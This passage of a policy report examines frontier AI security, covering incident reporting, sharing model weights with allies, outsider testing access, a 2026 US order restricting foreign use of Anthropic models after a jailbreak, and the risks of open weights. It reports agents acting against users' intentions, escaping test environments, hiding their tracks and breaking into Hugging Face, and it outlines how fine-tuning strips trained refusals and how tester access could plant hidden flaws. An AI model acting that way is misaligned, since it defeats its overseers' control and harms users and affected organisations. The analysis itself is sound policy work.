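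Legal protection for whistleblowers is limited. California's AI safety law protects some of them, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A protected channel to a regulator or court could let employees report a danger without publishing secrets, if it covered the people who work on the models.

Developers could also report to government directly. AI Frontiers has proposed that the US government require them to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. The proposal would also extend the voluntary tests at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to earlier stages of development. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, leading developers promised to work with independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

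Reporting only to the White House would not answer Kokotajlo's objection, because it could let the president in on the secret without telling anyone who might disagree. Reports to Congress or several agencies would be harder to suppress, but each additional reader could leak them. For now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

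Developers have been most open about safety findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the power to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

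Such findings can help other developers without giving them a model or a training method, but a detailed account of a weakness could also help an attacker. The findings are useful only if developers act on them. METR's May report described agents escaping from test environments and trying to cover their tracks, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

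## What does sharing with allies expose, and what does it depend on?

An owner that shares frontier AI with allies relies on their security as well as its own, and the allies rely on the owner to keep supplying them. How much each side risks depends mainly on whether the ally has its own copy of the weights or only hosted access.

### What leaves the owner's hands

Allied sharing takes five main forms, which differ in what the partner receives and how much of it the owner could take back after a dispute.

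| Form of sharing | What the partner receives | Can the owner take it back? | What the owner now has to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers | It can stop further use | Partners' accounts |
| Testing by a partner institute | Answers and test results, sometimes a view inside the model | It can stop further tests | Testers' accounts, reports and equipment |
| Weights on allied soil | A complete copy, or the building that houses one | Only if the partner cooperates | **Another complete target** |
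| Shared research | Methods and know-how | **No** | Everyone who learns them |
| Joint project | Whatever the members agree | Depends on the agreement | Possibly all of these at once |

An ally can host a model's weights without owning them. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for data centres that train its models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, an aggregator's version of an Australian newspaper report. Such a site would give Australia some leverage, because Australia would control its permits, electricity and policing. But the model would still belong to an American company, which would have to obey an American order about who could use it.

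The owner could instead hand the file to a company or public agency in the partner country. The partner could then keep running the model during a diplomatic dispute, but the owner could no longer monitor, repair or withdraw that copy without the partner's help.

Research is the hardest thing to limit once it is shared, because the owner cannot take back a method that a partner's scientists already know. The owner may not notice if the method leaks further, since a rival that uses it could plausibly have discovered it independently.

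### Letting partners test a model

Governments often want to examine a foreign model before they depend on it. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes what can go wrong when outsiders test a closed model.

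The danger depends partly on how much access the testers have. With "black-box" access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data or the ability to fine-tune the model, and "white-box" access adds the weights, the design and the training data. Deeper access improves the tests, because testers who see only the answers can easily misjudge why the model gave them, but it also exposes more to theft.

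Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access would help an attacker cause each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A selection of their ratings follows, with a dash where they gave none.

| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Working out how it was made | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
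|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | **High** | Medium | – | **High** | – |
| Model internals, to alter | Medium | – | **High** | Medium | **High** |
| Training data | – | **High** | Medium | **High** | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | **High** | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | **High** |

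Permission to alter the model carries the most risk overall. Someone who stole the login of a tester with this permission could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw, which would affect everyone who later used that version. Sharing test results is also risky, even though they contain no weights, because an attacker could start with the weaknesses that testers found. Stolen logins and forgotten permissions make every kind of access more dangerous.

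The ratings are based on three workshops and further consultations, which involved 39 experts in total. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how much access outsiders get. Some of the threats remain hypothetical, but at least one case shows that a model shared with trusted recipients can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without effective limits on copying, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

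Hurel and colleagues' matrix covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings apply to a partner state's institute by analogy at most. A state institute may have better guarded buildings and staff with security clearances. But it belongs to a government whose intelligence services might want access to the model, and a developer would find it harder to enforce a contract against a state than against a small company. The technical precautions, such as logins that expire automatically and protected environments from which testers cannot export files, should work for both kinds of tester.

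Governments also disagree about who may demand access. Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can require developers to let it evaluate general-purpose models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, developers are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is also their regulator.

### How the risk grows with each copy

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose that *n* sites each hold a copy, that each has a yearly chance *p* of being compromised, and that the risks are independent. The chance of losing the weights somewhere that year is

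1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

There is no public record of thefts from which to estimate *p*, so the 5% below is an assumption. For a mixed group, the chance of at least one breach is one minus the product of each site's chance of staying secure.

| Sites that hold the weights | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| One site at 5% | 5% |
| Five sites at 5% | 23% |
| Ten sites at 5% | 40% |
| Four sites at 5% and one at 20% | **35%** |

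One poor site therefore adds nearly as much risk as five extra good ones. Halving the risk at the poor site, from 20% to 10%, would cut the group's total from 35% to 27%, while halving it at all four good sites would cut the total only to 28%. An alliance with a limited budget should usually start by improving security at its weakest member, even if the stronger members would rather spend the money at home.

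Real risks are not independent, since the sites may share software or suppliers. If each of five sites had a 5% risk and all of it came from one shared flaw, the sites would fail together or not at all, so the chance of losing the weights would be 5% instead of 23%. However the sites are connected, the total risk is at least the risk at the weakest site and at most the sum of the risks at all the sites. For the group with one poor site, that is between 20% and 40%.

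Even that range assumes that each site's risk stays the same as the group grows. That risk may rise, because an attacker who learns how one partner guards the weights could use that knowledge against another.

Hosted use adds accounts to monitor but no copies of the weights. If 20 allied ministries each had a 10% chance of losing a login in a given year, the chance of at least one losing a login would be about 88%. That is much higher than any figure in the table, but the thief would get only the model's answers, and the owner could close the account once it discovered the theft. For an owner worried mainly about theft of the weights, many hosted customers may be safer than a single partner with its own copy.

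### An American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, allied democracies and leading companies pool money and chips to train frontier models at one heavily guarded American site. His candidates for membership include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

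Besides money, the allies would bring chipmaking, researchers and electricity. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to producing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. Belfield thinks these resources give allies some power to insist on a proper role. They could threaten to start a project without the United States, although he doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing the American military protection they depend on.

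Members would be notified and consulted, but the US government would make the decisions. Belfield's template is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries joined at one of three tiers depending on how much they paid, and the tier affected how much technology they received and when. An ally that disliked a decision could object or withdraw, but withdrawal would be a weak threat if the country had already paid its share and had no comparable model to use instead.

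Under the plan, members could use the finished model through hosted access, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country to adapt and run locally. On the assumptions used above, hosting everything at the American site would carry a 5% yearly risk of losing the weights. Licensing copies to seven partners as well would raise that risk to 34%.

Belfield compares the licensed copies to fuel that a central uranium enrichment plant sends to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. The comparison shows who would hold what, but it understates how hard diversion would be to detect. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so they would have to monitor every computer that could access it.

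He ranks allied, purely national and private projects on seven qualities. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, and last for feasibility. He ranks it second for security, above a private project but below a purely national one, which could impose the strictest rules on staff.

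Belfield answers the security problem by pointing out that the United States already shares military secrets with NATO and even more sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes, its partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is fair evidence that allies can meet demanding standards, but weaker evidence that they could do so in AI research. He notes that many government facilities admit only citizens, sometimes only people born in the country, and that members of an international project would need to accept one another's vetting. In 2024 he thought that no AI company yet had the defences to stop criminal syndicates, let alone states.

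Sharing would also require the project to tell its members when a large training run was due to start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because a rival that feared a surprise would know that many governments were watching. A spy would have more places to find the schedule, but it is worth far less than the weights.

The allies would still depend on Washington for access unless they held weights of their own. In June 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose that access.

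### Eighteen days in June

The White House published an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It proposed that developers voluntarily show certain new models to the US government before anyone else, including other trusted partners. A classified threshold would determine which models it covered. RUSI points out that on the same day, Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos model, which European organisations had been hoping for. Until then, Anthropic had offered Mythos to a small group of partners through its Project Glasswing programme.

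A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for general use. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not require this. The choice is understandable, because a company that correctly identified 99% of a million foreign users would still let 10,000 through. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

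G7 leaders met days later at Evian in France. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would not let the other members use the models. The article is consistent with the letter but is much weaker evidence, because it is secondhand and the outlet is partisan. President Trump and European leaders met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the heads of other AI companies at the summit. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion about access.

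*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, except to the small group that the government let back into Mythos 5 shortly before the end. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Australian report in Head Topics says that Washington partly reversed the ban only "after a couple of months", but it may be describing foreign access to Mythos, which stayed more limited than access to Fable.

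The direct damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and the letter did not cover Anthropic's older models. But a customer that had spent a year building a hospital system or a tax service on a model subject to the same order would have had no more notice.

### What Washington wanted

The government never gave a full public explanation. In his letter, Lutnick cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious it was.

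If the jailbreak was the real reason for the order, banning foreigners was a poor remedy. American criminals could use the jailbreak too, and most foreign customers would never try it. The best defence of the order is that export controls let the Commerce Department act quickly, and those controls apply to what reaches foreigners. A government that expected a hostile state to exploit the flaw within days might reasonably accept a crude remedy for a short time. That argument would be more persuasive if officials had published their evidence afterwards.

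RUSI offers a more political explanation. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the US Defense Department over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". RUSI therefore sees the order partly as a demonstration of what Washington could do to a developer. After the G7 meeting, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. This does not prove that the jailbreak was a pretext, but it does mean that an ally could lose a service because of a dispute between its supplier and Washington.

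The administration then became more closely involved in deciding who could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were choosing which companies and organisations got access. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases. The distinction between a request and an approval may matter in an American court, but it would make little difference to a foreign customer waiting for the model.

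By the end of July the government was close to completing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was unclear which models the framework would cover, how reviews would work and whether it was truly voluntary. These questions remained on 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described it as a licensing system in practice.

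For allies, the most important of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy about the framework is defensible, since a published list of the abilities that worry officials could help an attacker. Secrecy about the rule on allied access is harder to defend, because an ally that doesn't know when it would be cut off has to prepare for every circumstance or none.

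### Staying close to Washington

Several allies have responded by tying themselves more closely to the United States. On 15 November 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration with it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, which the declaration defines to include knowledge as well as goods and software.

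The San Francisco Declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Some members have a lot at stake. The United Arab Emirates, for example, announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United States in 2025, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). If frontier weights go to such a site, its security will matter as much as that of any laboratory in California.

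The membership also differs from the democracies Belfield had in mind. The first signatories included two Gulf monarchies but not Canada, France or Taiwan. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cited a *Financial Times* interview with the American official in charge. Members chosen for their chips, money and minerals may not be the ones whose security services trust one another most.

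The terms reported so far concern protection and supply. They set up working groups on security, innovation policy, AI adoption and supply chains, but none guarantees a signatory the use of an American model. Partners have therefore accepted a duty to protect the technology without a promise of access in return. China's foreign ministry objected to the declaration, saying that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups in AI.

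Some American politicians want a firmer offer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who is helping to lead a push for AI regulation, told an Australian newspaper that Washington had been wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes partners and that Australia should get priority. Her party won a majority in Congress in November's elections, so the idea is more likely to succeed than it was in June. A promise written into law would be harder for a president to break than an informal one, but Congress has not passed such a law.

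Companies can make promises too. After the American tariffs of 2025, Microsoft told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. A lawsuit might delay or overturn such an order, but it would not help much in a case like June's, when Anthropic switched the models off within a day of receiving the letter.

### Building a model without the United States

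Other responses aim at independence. Soon after the June order, British companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design what they called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed measures to build up European software and computing infrastructure. RUSI doubts either will bring real independence but thinks orders like the June one will push more countries to try. Countries with less money may turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

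An ally gains little protection from buying from several American companies. If two suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. But if both must obey the same government and that government is the main danger, the chance of losing both stays close to 10%, so the ally needs a second supplier outside that government's control to reduce the risk much.

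*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating one. The plan, drafted at Oxford, is for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Seven months before the June order, the paper warned that a frontier state could threaten to cut off its customers completely. The order is therefore good evidence of that danger, but not evidence that the proposed remedy would work.

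They think a bridge power that adopts American or Chinese systems gives the supplier control over its data, prices and services, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Open models reduce this dependence, but they trail the best closed ones, and governments may stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models. A single national champion would be expensive and would probably still lag. They conclude that only a joint project could keep up at an affordable cost.

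| | American-led partnership | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Where training takes place | One site in the United States | A few core facilities in member states |
| Who decides | The US government, after consulting members | Appointed managers, overseen by members |
| Who holds the weights | The American site, and possibly licensed bodies elsewhere | Left to the founding members; licensing is the working assumption |
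| Who learns the methods | Limited by strict security rules | Members, through regular sharing of findings |
| Security | Run by the US national security community | No detailed standard |
| What could defeat it | An American decision to exclude partners | A quarrel among members, or the loss of American chips |

#### Whether it could work

Computing power is the largest obstacle. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about one-fourteenth as many. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. These would narrow the gap considerably if the American total did not grow.

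Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. At the 2028 price, the EU's existing commitments of a little over €20 billion would pay for roughly one cluster. The training-run estimate may also be low. Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, compared with the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for that year.

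They reply that a joint project does not have to match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier for much less money, and the partnership could concentrate on trustworthy models for governments and industries that need reliability more than ability. This approach could plausibly give the partners a dependable model of their own, but it seems less likely to keep them level with the best systems, particularly if those systems begin to speed up their developers' research.

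The plan is also optimistic about recruiting researchers. According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people born elsewhere who have spent their careers in California, so it measures how many researchers have some tie to a bridge power, not how many would move. High salaries might persuade some to move, and so might American rules that shut foreign employees out of their own company's models, as the June order did at Anthropic.

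#### What it would expose

The plan covers theft in much less detail than dependence. It warns that the owner of a foreign data centre could tamper with a model or steal data, so it calls for members to use computers on their own territory. It also notes that the project would depend on industrial secrets, but it sets no security level and does not specify who would vet the staff or inspect the sites.

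The risk of theft would also rise with the number of copies. If three core facilities each held the weights and had a 5% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14%. If ten members each insisted on a copy, it would be 40%. Members that joined to escape dependence on Washington might be reluctant to depend on a server in Paris or Seoul instead, so there would be political pressure for more copies.

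Sharing research findings would create a similar problem. Under the plan, members would share findings regularly, and countries could join at different levels of commitment. This makes joining more attractive but also gives more people access to findings they could leak. The members could limit the risk by sharing the model with every member and the methods only with those who run the core facilities, but smaller members would then be more like customers than partners.

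Shared control could also slow urgent decisions. Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to find it hard to agree on withholding the technology, and they regard this as a safeguard against monopoly. The same disagreement could delay a suspension if testers discovered a dangerous flaw. Washington acted within three days of Fable 5's release, while a council of ten governments might have taken three weeks, even if it treated its allies more fairly.

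According to the plan itself, the partnership would also still need American chips. An embargo would take effect more slowly on chips than on hosted access, because chips a country already owns would keep working, while hosted access would stop at once. Future chips could reduce this difference. Belfield discusses chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it cryptographically. If the United States held one of the keys, it could remotely block a partner from training its next model, even on chips the partner already owned.

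## What changes when the weights are published?

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. It needs its own hardware, but not an account or anyone's permission. The developer loses control over all users, including people it would never have accepted as customers.

### What the publisher gives up

Publication affects each asset differently.

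| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | **Lost permanently** | Each user must check its own copy | Lasts as long as someone keeps a copy and can run it |
| Research ideas | Partly lost: the file exposes the model's design, but not its training data or code | Outsiders can test some of the developer's claims | Others can build on what the file shows |
| Outputs | Users can keep questions and answers to themselves | No central filter or repair | No quotas, bans or identity checks |
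| Computing power | Not affected | Users secure their own machines | Users must buy or rent their own |

Anthropic could accuse Moonshot of copying Claude because the requests had passed through Anthropic's servers. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see what they send it. This keeps a hospital's patient records private, but it also hides a criminal's questions from the developer.

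Publishers therefore know little about how people use their models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across all American use may be higher, because companies that run a model themselves send nothing through OpenRouter, or lower, because companies content with one closed supplier don't need such a service.

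Whether a correction helps depends on what was wrong. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a model and 95% of them install a corrected version. If the correction fixes a flaw that exposes users' own data, 9,500 organisations are safer. If it removes an ability to write malicious code, anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

### How well safeguards survive modification

A hosted model usually has two kinds of protection: filters that screen requests and answers, and training that teaches the model to refuse some requests. The filters are not part of the weight file, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them. The trained refusals are in the weights, but an attacker can remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers the kind of request it used to refuse. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already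 has the underlying knowledge.

Özcan and colleagues count the ease of bypassing safeguards through fine-tuning among the main risks of open weights. *Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models, reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip the safety controls from one freely licensed model, though this does not show that they succeeded. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This suggests that attackers find open models useful, but it is weaker evidence that they had to remove any safeguards first.

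Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. That difference matters to a business whose customers might trick its chatbot, but it matters less to an attacker with the weights, who can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

Some developers now try to weaken the dangerous ability itself. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker then has to teach the model a skill instead of persuading it to use one it already has. But finding software flaws draws on general programming skill, so a developer may not be able to remove much of that ability without making the model worse at programming. Dario Amodei, writing for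 Anthropic, mentions research by his company and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open weights safer, though he does not claim that it has solved the problem.

The most useful test before release is one run on the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled attacker could make. A high refusal rate reveals little about what that version could do. In OpenAI's own test, the wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its specialised cyber version was probably due more to how often each model refused than to how capable each was.

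### Harmful compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. In symbols, with *H* for expected harm,

marginal risk = *H*(with the release) − *H*(without it)

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about its marginal risk, because they make different assumptions about what would happen without the release. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, and 4% of those attempts would succeed with help from a new open model.

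| What would happen without the release | Success rate without it | Successful attacks the release adds in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals would have only search engines and textbooks | 1% | **30** |
| They would use the best model already public | 3% | 10 |
| They would also misuse a hosted version of the new model | 3.5% | 5 |
| A rival would publish an equally good model after six months | 3%, then 4% | 5, and none after that |

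A release looks most harmful when compared with search engines, but that comparison is the wrong one for a developer to use if similar models are already public. Comparing it with a rival's future release makes it look almost harmless. This suits developers, since two of them could each justify publishing on the grounds that the other soon will.

Small additions also accumulate. If five releases each raise the success rate by one percentage point, each adds only ten attacks a year, but together they add 50. A government responsible for preventing the attacks has to consider all five releases, even though each developer may reasonably consider only its own.

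The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the new model made attacks so easy that criminals tried 2,000 times a year, 80 would succeed, which is 50 more than with the best model already public, rather than 10 more.

Much of the argument over Chinese models depends on the baseline, meaning which models are already available. If an equally able Chinese model is available, an American company prevents little harm by withholding its own. If Chinese companies stop publishing, the next American release adds more danger than the same model would have added if they had continued.

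### Does openness remove the single point of failure?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that now has more than 230 signatories, argues against relying on a few closed models. It is right that publishing the weights removes the single point of failure for copies already in use, because no bankruptcy, power cut or government order can stop every copy at once.

The supply of new models is more fragile, because few organisations can pay for frontier training. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a study of proposed Chinese export controls by the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts only four Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024. They came from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights,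 that model would still work, but Anysphere would need a different base model for the next version.

Distribution is concentrated too. Many developers get open models from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run these models and helped lead the open letter, confirmed in September that it was buying the site. One company would then have influence over the chips, the main hosting site and the political campaign. Users could move to another site, and LLaMA's spread over BitTorrent shows that a popular model doesn't need an official host. But a business may not want to install a file from an unknown source.

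An attacker could replace a genuine model on the hosting site with an altered one. Users can protect themselves by checking the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. According to Uren, DoorDash, a food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it checks these hashes and accepts only secure file formats. If 50,000 people a day downloaded a popular model and only 10% checked the hash, a replacement that went unnoticed for three days would reach 135,000 people who had not checked.

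A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher listed. The check is worthless if the attacker could also change the listed hash, and it cannot detect flaws the publisher introduced, deliberately or not. The congressional report warns that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is true of any AI system. That is a fair objection to singling out Chinese models, but it does not resolve the concern about hidden flaws.

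Users need chips, electricity and engineers as well as the weights. A September article on Lawfare, an American website on national security law, argues that free weights can still leave a country dependent on the technology around them. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* notes that most institutions lack the means to build frontier models themselves. Published weights let these institutions use a frontier model, but not build a replacement when it becomes outdated.

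### Will the publishers keep publishing?

China showed signs of doubt about open weights in July 2026, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

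In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) thought the Chinese government was moving towards three tiers. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, however, Webster (2026) thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

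On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and unpublished methods of a model that passed any one of several thresholds. ChinaTalk lists three:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten best on some recognised measure

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the threshold for calculations, but Kimi K3 passed the one for parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data". The proposal was still a draft on 20 November, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. A temporary duty to register exports had already taken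 effect.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. The evidence since then is mixed. On 22 October, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft also promises quick, automatic licences for open-source exports. But by mid-November Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. The proposed rules may have influenced that decision, or Alibaba may simply have wanted to sell access.

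*China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, points out that Beijing could later slow down or refuse even automatic licences. Foreigners could still use Chinese models as a hosted service without a licence. A country that chose open Chinese models to avoid depending on American servers could therefore end up depending on Chinese servers for the newest models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had already cautioned that state support for open models might not last.

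American companies offer no firm alternative. The Manhattan Institute describes their open releases as voluntary and occasional, so developers cannot plan around the next one. China's draft rules may even bring some releases forward, because they exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

### The case for open weights

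*Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reported on 24 July that the open letter began with 25 signatories. Its later supporters include OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, so the signatories do not all gain from openness in the same way. They make both economic and safety arguments.

The economic argument for publishing weights is that companies should be able to use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. They can also keep control of their data, and competition should lower prices. Good evidence supports some of this. The congressional report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, although it did not work out what companies spend when they run a model themselves. Airbnb told the investigators that open models offered full flexibility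 and closed ones limited flexibility.

On safety, the signatories concede that a developer can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They expect more people to find flaws when more people can examine a model, as happened with open-source software.

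Software is an imperfect comparison. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its trillions of numbers, as a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code. Researchers can usefully test how an open model behaves and study its internal workings, but they may miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. An old version of a powerful AI model might also give a criminal much more help than an old, unrepaired text editor would.

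Amodei accepts the arguments about access and competition and opposes a ban on open weights. He mainly objects to the assumption that wide access helps defenders. He argues that an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. His company sells closed models and has an interest in the outcome, but he asks for the same safety tests for closed and open models. The signatories' best answer is that nobody has shown that currently available models create such a danger. Amodei wants to find out before release, because afterwards it would be too late.

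### The case for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how openly to release each model based on its risk. A developer would test the model and publish it only if the evidence supported that much openness. The developer might publish a translation model at once, offer a stronger model to vetted researchers, and keep on its own servers a model that could help with biological weapons.

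Such a policy need not reduce the number of releases. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American developers some protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and copying. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule once independent evaluators had cleared them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

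The best objection is that evaluators make mistakes, and a mistake about an open model is permanent. If evaluators catch 90% of dangerous models and test ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. That is still much better than publishing all ten, but it means a borderline model needs stricter tests for publication than for hosted access, which the developer can withdraw.

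Simple thresholds are also easy to misjudge or evade. A developer could stay under China's proposed limit with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be more dangerous than a larger one. A top-ten ranking could instead catch a model for being popular or cheap to train, although neither makes it dangerous. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would be fairer, but they are slower and depend on the tester thinking of the right danger.

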